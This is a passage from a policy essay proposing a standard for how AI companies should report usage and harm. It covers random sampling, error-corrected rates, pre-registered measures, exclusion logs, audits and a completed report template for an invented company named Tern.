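Strauss and colleagues at the Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit, propose using securities law. American public companies already report important events to investors on Form 8-K, usually within four business days, and file a longer annual report, the 10-K. The researchers would add AI incidents to the 8-K and a permanent section on AI to the 10-K. They examined more than 7,800 8-K filings about AI and found that around two thirds were overwhelmingly positive. That figure would be easier to interpret alongside the share for filings on other subjects, since companies also use the form to announce new products.

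Strauss and colleagues take as their model a 2023 rule that requires public companies to report important cyberattacks in this way. They write that the rule "seems to have worked", but they cite only the rule itself, which can't show what happened afterwards.

Securities law already applies to Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, but it only requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. That includes the share of Anthropic's revenue that comes from customers who break its rules. It doesn't include a man's use of Claude to write abusive messages to his former wife, or even 10,000 such cases if they had no effect on sales.

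The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, has also focused on investors. Its *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI* announced draft recommendations for companies in any industry. It argues that companies don't need a new reporting standard, only guidance on applying existing ones to AI. This would save them work, and many large companies already follow such standards. But reports written for investors are unlikely to show parents how often a chatbot gives teenagers bad advice.

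The proposal from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) is closer to what the public needs. CDT wants companies to publish summary statistics on use in high-stakes areas such as health care and education, and to ask experts in those areas which figures would be useful. CDT also warns that companies can use transparency reports to serve their own interests. That risk depends largely on how much freedom a company has to choose the sample, the measures and the dates.

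### The sample and the rates

A balanced standard would first require AI developers to measure benefit and harm in the same sample of conversations. Each developer would draw the sample at random from all its products and label every conversation for both ordinary and harmful use. Drug trials similarly measure benefits and side effects in the same patients.

CDT gives the example of Google, which stopped Gemini from answering questions about elections anywhere in the world after researchers found in 2024 that chatbots often gave wrong information about American elections. The ban prevented some wrong answers and some useful ones. Without knowing how many people asked Gemini about elections, and how good its answers were, nobody outside Google could judge whether the ban did more good than harm.

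Each result should be a rate, with its denominator and margin of error. Since 2021, for example, YouTube has published its violative view rate, the share of all views that go to videos breaking its rules. YouTube has reviewers check a sample of videos and publishes the result as a range. For the last quarter of 2020, the range was 0.16% to 0.18%, or 16 to 18 views in every 10,000.

This rate is much more useful than a count of deleted videos, because it covers the harmful material that YouTube failed to remove in time. But it still depends on YouTube's rules. If YouTube allows a kind of video it used to ban, the rate falls even if viewers see the same videos. A company that changes a definition should publish the figure under both the old and new definitions for at least one reporting period.

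AI companies can fairly object that automated labels are too unreliable for rare harms. If the company knows how often its software makes mistakes, it can correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose the software flags 1.2% of conversations as harassment, and that it catches 90% of real harassment and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. The true share of harassment is then about 0.22%. If the false alarm rate is 0.9% instead, the true share is about 0.34%, and if it is 1.1%, about 0.11%, so a difference of 0.2 percentage points in the false alarm rate changes the estimate threefold.

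People would have to check about 38,000 harmless conversations to measure a false alarm rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points. A large company can afford that, but it conflicts with users' privacy. The company could ask some users for permission to review their conversations, although those who agree may differ from those who refuse. It could also have a stronger model recheck every flag, which would reduce the number of false alarms. If neither method gives a precise rate, the company can still publish an upper limit, such as "below 0.02%", which is much more useful than no figure.

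Publishing usage rates poses little risk to privacy. Minimum group sizes protect people when software writes a description of what a few of them did, but the rate for a category fixed in advance, such as "requests for fake reviews", reveals nothing about any individual, even if only 37 conversations in a million belong to it.

### The measures and the cases

The company should announce its list of measures before it collects the data, so that it can't drop the embarrassing ones afterwards. Medicine adopted this approach because researchers often published only the trials that worked. In 2004, the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials that had been registered before the first patient joined.

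Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one American institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration became standard for such trials, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, only two did. Medicine changed in other ways over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

Someone also needs to check reports against the registered plans. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) did this for 67 trials in five leading journals and found that only nine had reported their outcomes properly. The others had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. Similarly, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that some AI companies had stopped disclosing information they used to provide.

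With a fixed list of measures, however, a company can improve its score without improving its product. If the measure is how often a chatbot gives suicidal users a helpline number, the company can print the number under every reply. One remedy is to pair measures that are hard to improve together, such as how often users show signs of suicidal planning and how often clinicians judge the chatbot's whole answer to be sound. Another is for the auditor to choose a few extra measures after the reporting period ends, when the company can no longer prepare for them.

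A list also misses harms that nobody thought of. The company should therefore keep looking for new patterns of use, as Anthropic's Insights tool does, and add common ones to the next list. Outside experts should help choose the measures, as CDT suggests, because a company choosing alone might never add a category for erotic stories.

Threat reports and success stories would remain, because readers can't learn from a rate how a group of spies worked. But the company should publish the rule it used to choose its cases and the number of cases the rule covered. Surgeons do a simple version of this when they publish a consecutive case series, which includes every patient who had an operation between two dates, even those who did badly.

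An AI company could publish every investigation that involved a confirmed victim, plus a few others picked at random. For success stories, it could approach customers at random, including some who had cancelled.

The strongest objection to this rule is that publishing some cases would help attackers or spoil a police investigation. The company could leave out the details of those cases but still count them. Readers would know, for example, that it had published 38 of 40 cases and why it had withheld two, and this would tell an attacker nothing useful.

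### Exclusions, dates and audits

Every usage study leaves something out, so the standard should require a log of exclusions and redactions. The log would list each group of conversations the company left out, the group's approximate size and the reason for leaving it out. Medical journals similarly ask for a diagram showing how many patients left a trial at each stage.

The California and New York laws are a good model for redactions. Under both, a developer may remove information from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A usage report could follow the same rule. If a company considers its exact number of conversations a trade secret, it could publish a range, such as 1 to 3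 billion, and show the auditor the true figure. Readers could then roughly estimate the number of harmful conversations.

Reporting dates should be fixed too, so that a company can't quietly shelve an embarrassing quarterly report, as Facebook did in 2021. Strauss and colleagues point out that periodic reports can also delay important news, which is why American companies file 8-Ks between their regular reports. A usage standard could likewise require figures every six months and prompt notice of any serious discovery. If prompt notice would expose a weakness, the company could have a fixed period to repair it first. Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

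Outside audit comes last because an auditor needs the other elements to check against. Meta provides the nearest precedent. In 2022, it published the accounting firm EY's assessment of Meta's enforcement figures for the last quarter of 2021, including estimates of how much harmful content users saw. EY concluded that Meta had fairly stated the figures according to Meta's own criteria. The assessment made invented figures or bad arithmetic much less likely, but it couldn't show that Meta had chosen sensible definitions.

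An auditor of an AI company should check more than the company's arithmetic. It could draw its own sample from the usage logs, relabel it, and test whether the exclusions log is complete. The company would probably pay for the audit, as companies do for financial audits, which would give the auditor some reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce that problem by choosing the auditor.

Audits would be the main cost for small developers. Labelling a million conversations with Anthropic's tool would cost only about $490 at 2024 prices, but lawyers, clinicians and auditors cost far more, so a small company could publish the figures without an audit.

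Existing laws distinguish small companies from large ones in different ways. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, while the DSA's strictest rules start at 45 million monthly users in the EU. A companion chatbot with 10 million teenage users and little revenue would meet neither threshold. For a usage standard, a user threshold lower than the DSA's would make more sense, because revenue is a poor measure of how many people a company's chatbot could harm.

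### A completed template

Here is how Tern, the invented chatbot company, might complete such a report for January to June. It announced the measures the previous December.

| Item | Tern's entry |
|---|---|
| Total use | 2 billion conversations; 60 million active accounts |
| Sample | 1 million conversations, chosen at random from every day and every plan |
| Exclusions | Business customers whose contracts forbid analysis, about 12% of all use and not part of the total above |
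| Labels | One model labels every conversation; a stronger model rechecks harmful ones; people checked 40,000 conversations with users' permission |
| Changed definitions | "Coursework" now includes job training; the old definition would give 12.5% |
| Bans | 300,000 accounts (0.5%): 240,000 for spam, 45,000 for unsupported locations, 15,000 for harmful use |
| Mistaken bans | 9,000 appeals, 900 successful; in a random check of 1,000 bans without an appeal, 20 were mistakes |
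| Abuse cases | Rule: every investigation with a confirmed victim. 40 qualified, 38 published, 2 withheld at the request of police; 5 others published at random |
| Success stories | 20 customers approached at random; 12 agreed, and Tern published all 12, including 4 who had cancelled |
| Trials of benefit | 3 registered: one found a gain, one found no clear difference, one is still running |
| Redactions | Types of malware requested, because the list would show attackers what Tern detects; the auditor saw it |
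| Audit | An outside firm relabelled 10,000 conversations, and Tern raised its figure for harassment from 0.04% to 0.06% |
| Next report | Due on March 1, covering July to December |

The rates would go in a second table, with ordinary and harmful uses side by side.

| Measure | Share of conversations | Range | Estimated number in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 41% | 39–43% | 820 million |
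| Coursework | 14% | 13–15% | 280 million |
| Health questions | 8% | 7.5–8.5% | 160 million |
| Sexual content | 3.1% | 2.7–3.5% | 62 million |
| Requests for fake reviews | 0.2% | 0.15–0.26% | 4 million |
| Harassment of a real person | 0.06% | 0.04–0.09% | 1.2 million |
| Signs of suicidal planning | 0.05% | 0.03–0.08% | 1 million |
| Requests for malware | Below 0.02% | Too rare to measure more exactly | Fewer than 400,000 |

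Tern also had clinicians read 1,000 of its answers to health questions, again with users' permission. The clinicians judged 91% of the answers sound, with a range of 89% to 93%.

Readers could learn things from this report that they can't work out from any AI company's current publications. If 9% of Tern's health answers are unsound, and the answers that clinicians read were typical, Tern gave about 14 million unsound answers in six months, at least 35 times the number of malware requests. One malware request can do far more damage than one unsound answer about a rash, so the comparison doesn't settle which problem is worse. But a threat report would have covered only the malware, and a usage study would have counted all 160 million health conversations without separating the unsound answers from the rest.

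According to the entry on bans, Tern reversed 900 bans on appeal. If 2% of the other 291,000 bans were mistakes, Tern also wrongly banned about 5,800 people who never appealed. Tern would look more careless than a company that published only its successful appeals, even if that company made far more mistakes.

The template can't add up benefits and harms, but people who disagree about the balance would have the same figures to argue from.

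### Mandatory or voluntary

The best argument for a legal requirement is that, without one, a candid company such as Tern risks looking worse than a less candid rival. If every large company had to complete the same template, candour would no longer put any of them at a disadvantage.

Lawmakers in California and New York chose mandates for a related reason. Both legislatures found that major developers had voluntarily published plans for managing risk, but that "not all developers" provided enough consistent information. Wan and colleagues likewise don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the subjects where companies disclose least. They found that five of the biggest companies all scored in the middle of their index, and suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to earn a high one.

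Some people who don't want heavy regulation also support mandates. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Companies sometimes support new duties too. OpenAI backed a California law that limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires safety plans, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026).

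The main argument for voluntary standards is that nobody yet knows which measures are best. Anthropic published its prompts, changed its categories and let outsiders run studies without being legally required to. A statute written in 2024 might have required a count of chatbot conversations and missed the agents that now do much of the work. SB 243 shows how a mandate can lock in a poor measure, since operators will have to report referrals without a denominator until the legislature changes the law. The Partnership on AI avoids this problem because it can revise its guidance whenever practice changes. But a company like xAI, which tied for last in the transparency index, can ignore voluntary guidance without legal penalty.

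A sensible compromise would be to put the structure into law and leave the list of measures to a body that can revise it every year. The structure (the random sample, denominators, exclusions log, timetable and audit) would suit almost any AI product, but categories such as "coursework" or "requests for malware" will need to change as people find new uses for AI.

Congress may decide how much freedom US states have to try this. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A Senate draft would also override state AI laws and would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*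 (2026). Audits twice a year would be more than any state now requires. Their value to the public would depend on whether auditors had to examine how people use the models and whether anyone outside the government could read the results.
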